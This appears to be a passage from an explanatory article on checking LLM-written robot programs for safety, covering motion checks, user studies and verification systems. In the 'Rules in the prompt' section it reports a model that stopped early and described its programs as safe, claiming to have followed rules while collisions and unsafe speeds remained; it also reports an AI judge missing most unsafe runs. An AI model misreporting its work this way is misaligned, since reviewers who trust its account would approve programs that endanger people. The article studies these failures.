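| Joint speed | Part of the arm exceeds the recommended speed | Part of the arm exceeds the robot's maximum speed |
| Gripper direction | The gripper moves quickly in the direction its fingers point, and could stab someone | The same movement is faster or more direct |
| Pinch points | Two parts of the arm come close together | The gap is small enough to be dangerous |

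The joint-speed check takes the position of each part at two successive moments and calculates

speed = distance moved ÷ time taken.

Suppose the elbow moves four centimetres along x and three along y in 0.04 seconds. That is five centimetres in a straight line, at 1.25 metres per second. The recommended limit is one metre per second, so the software gives a warning. It repeats the calculation for every part of the arm and every pair of successive moments, and reports an error as soon as any part exceeds the maximum speed.

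Despite its name, this check measures how fast parts of the arm travel, not how fast the joints turn. A joint turning at three radians per second moves a point ten centimetres from it at 0.3 metres per second and a point half a metre from it at 1.5 metres per second. Travel speed matters more for the safety of anyone standing in the way, although turning speed matters more for the motor.

*LabApprentice* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) limits the turning speed instead. All movements of its laboratory arm go through one program, which rejects any that are faster than 30 degrees per second or outside the joints' limits. The program can also keep the arm's tool away from obstacles, but the AI agent that requests the movement supplies the list of obstacles. If the agent leaves a beaker off the list, the program will accept a path through it. A person beside the robot could compare the list with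 what is on the bench.

### What the checks did for 18 users

Kim and colleagues tested RoboCritics with 18 people aged 19 to 68. All could chat with the model and watch a simulation, but only nine had the five checks. When a check reported a problem, those nine could press a fix button, which sent the message to the model and produced a new program. Each person had up to ten minutes per task.

The researchers ran the same five checks on every program. On each check, a program scored two points for no issue, one for a warning and none for an error, for a maximum total of ten.

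| Task | Mean score with checks | Mean score without checks | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recycling objects | 6.78 | 5.56 | Yes |
| Sorting apples | 6.67 | 5.44 | Yes |
| Preparing breakfast | 5.56 | 3.89 | No |

Participants who had the checks were working towards the measure used to score them, so their gain partly reflects optimising for it. Fewer collisions and lower speeds are still real improvements, but the score doesn't show whether the programs completed their tasks. A program that never moved the arm could score close to ten without preparing any of the breakfast. The researchers didn't report a separate score for task success, and problems with the real gripper kept participants from seeing their tasks carried out in full.

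The programs also triggered warnings. A program that scores seven has lost three points, so at least two of the five checks must each have produced a warning.

Participants decided which checks to turn on, and mostly chose those for collisions, speed and space. One was not concerned about joint speed because they assumed a barrier would separate people from the robot. The software could not check this assumption, which may hold in a factory but not in a kitchen.

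Another participant admitted to "just being kind of lazy" and pressed the fix button without studying the new code, planning to press it again if the fix didn't work. A third complained that a fix left the arm stuck trying to avoid an object it could have moved over. The software can rerun its checks after each fix, but a person has to confirm that the new program still does the task.

### Rules in the prompt

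Kim and colleagues compared two ways of correcting the model's code on the same three tasks, without participants. In the simpler version, the model was told to check its own code against rules in the prompt and revise anything that might break them. In the other, the motion checks examined each program and sent the results back to the model. The model had up to five attempts at each task.

| Task | Score with rules in the prompt | Score with motion checks |
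|---|---|---|
| Recycling objects | 5, after 2 attempts | 8, after 5 attempts |
| Sorting apples | 8, after 3 attempts | 8, after 5 attempts |
| Preparing breakfast | 6, after 2 attempts | 7, after 5 attempts |

With the rules in its prompt, the model stopped early and described its programs as safe despite collisions, high speeds and dangerous gripper movements. It often wrote that it had followed a rule, for instance by reducing the speed, when the motion was still unsafe. The extra attempts may explain part of the difference in scores, and the comparison covered only three tasks. The early stops matter more, because a reviewer who trusted the model's own report would have approved unsafe programs.

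With both versions, pinch points often remained after the last attempt. Kim and colleagues partly blame the small number of attempts, the limited function library and the arm's starting position. The model cleared speed warnings by lowering the speed, but slowing an arm doesn't widen the gap between two of its parts. If a pinch-point warning remains, the person has to reject the program or keep everyone's hands out of reach.

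Yang and colleagues found a larger difference with a four-legged robot that had to obey up to ten rules, such as turning on the coffee machine before picking up a book. The robot obeyed every rule in 34% of runs when the rules were in GPT-4's prompt, and in 100% when there was a separate check whose formulas experts had verified. It completed 98% of its tasks in both cases.

Newer models follow rules better than older ones, but they still break some. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, 90% of GPT-5.5's valid household plans broke no safety rule. In a different simulator with different tasks, where the model also chose the detailed actions, 67% of the runs were safe. A model may also follow a rule only in part. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) gives the example of a robot that slows to 50% of full speed near a person when the limit is 30%. Ordinary software that caps the speed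 would keep the robot at or below 30%.

### Checks that have to wait

Some checks can't finish before the robot starts. A household robot may not have a complete map, and people move chairs. VeBot therefore checks the program as far as the known map allows, runs that part, updates the map and checks the next part. For instance, after fetching a remote control from the table, it may find that something now blocks the way back. The language model then rewrites the rest of the program.

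VeBot succeeded in more than 88% of 35 simulated tasks with each of five models, while the other methods succeeded in less than 60%. In 15 tasks on a real robot with GPT-4o, VeBot succeeded in 93%, compared with 40% for Code as Policies. VeBot could correct a program up to five times, while Code as Policies had only one attempt. However, two other methods that also allowed corrections reached 47% and 53%.

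Nie and colleagues counted a task as successful if the program ran without errors, collisions or planning failures. One of their vague requests was "I am thirsty", and a robot that responded by bringing an empty bottle could count as successful by this standard.

When a reviewer approves such a program at the start, the software has checked only part of it. The reviewer must trust the later checks to stop the robot in time, and must also decide beforehand whether the model may then continue with new code. VeBot can also miss an obstacle that moves after VeBot has checked a part of the program, a problem its developers have left for future work.

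### Can checks replace reading?

There are good reasons to let software do much of the reading. It applies the same checks to the two-hundredth program of the week as to the first. It can check every path through a program and calculate speeds that nobody could work out by reading the code. A check for gripper openings above 0.8 will find every one written into the program, while the programmers tested by Kaufman and colleagues missed about half of the incorrect assertions.

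The main objection to rule-based checks is that they cover only the hazards somebody foresaw. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, call such checks "structurally blind to everything else". Their own system, SafeGate, looks for hazards before the model writes any code. If someone asks a robot to bring hot coffee to their daughter, a model lists what could go wrong and any missing information, such as the daughter's age. Fixed rules then decide whether to allow the request, reject it or ask the user a question. If no rule covers a listed hazard, SafeGate won't proceed until the user helps to add one.

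This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the model still has to identify the hazard. It also relies on an end user to help write a safety rule, which is an engineer's job. Having another model judge the robot's actions is no substitute, because Zhan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 missed nearly 83% of unsafe simulated runs, though it correctly labelled 95% of safe ones.

Human readers may also miss unforeseen hazards, and no experiment has compared them with software on generated robot programs. But a person has the clear advantage of knowing what they want. *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements* (2026) points out that conventional tools for checking business software can't tell whether a program does what the business intended. Suppose someone asks a robot to clear the table, and the program puts a half-finished jigsaw in the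 recycling. The program uses only allowed commands, moves the arm slowly and avoids collisions, but the jigsaw's owner would object at once if a summary mentioned that step.

It therefore makes sense to ask end users about the items in the third column, and to stop asking them to look for wrong units, excessive speeds and missing prerequisites.

| Level | Software | End user | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
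| Text | Are the commands and parameters allowed? | Are these the right objects, places and amounts? | Do the limits, units and axes match this robot? |
| Logic | Does every route obey the rules? | Does this room or person need another rule? | Does each formula mean what its English version says? |
| Motion | Does the simulated arm move too fast, hit anything or create a pinch point? | Does the software's list include everything and everyone nearby? | Are the thresholds safe, and does the simulation match the robot? |

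A report that always reads "No problems found" can make people complacent. A more useful message would list what the software checked and what it didn't, such as "The software found no collisions with the six objects on this list. It did not check for people or pets."
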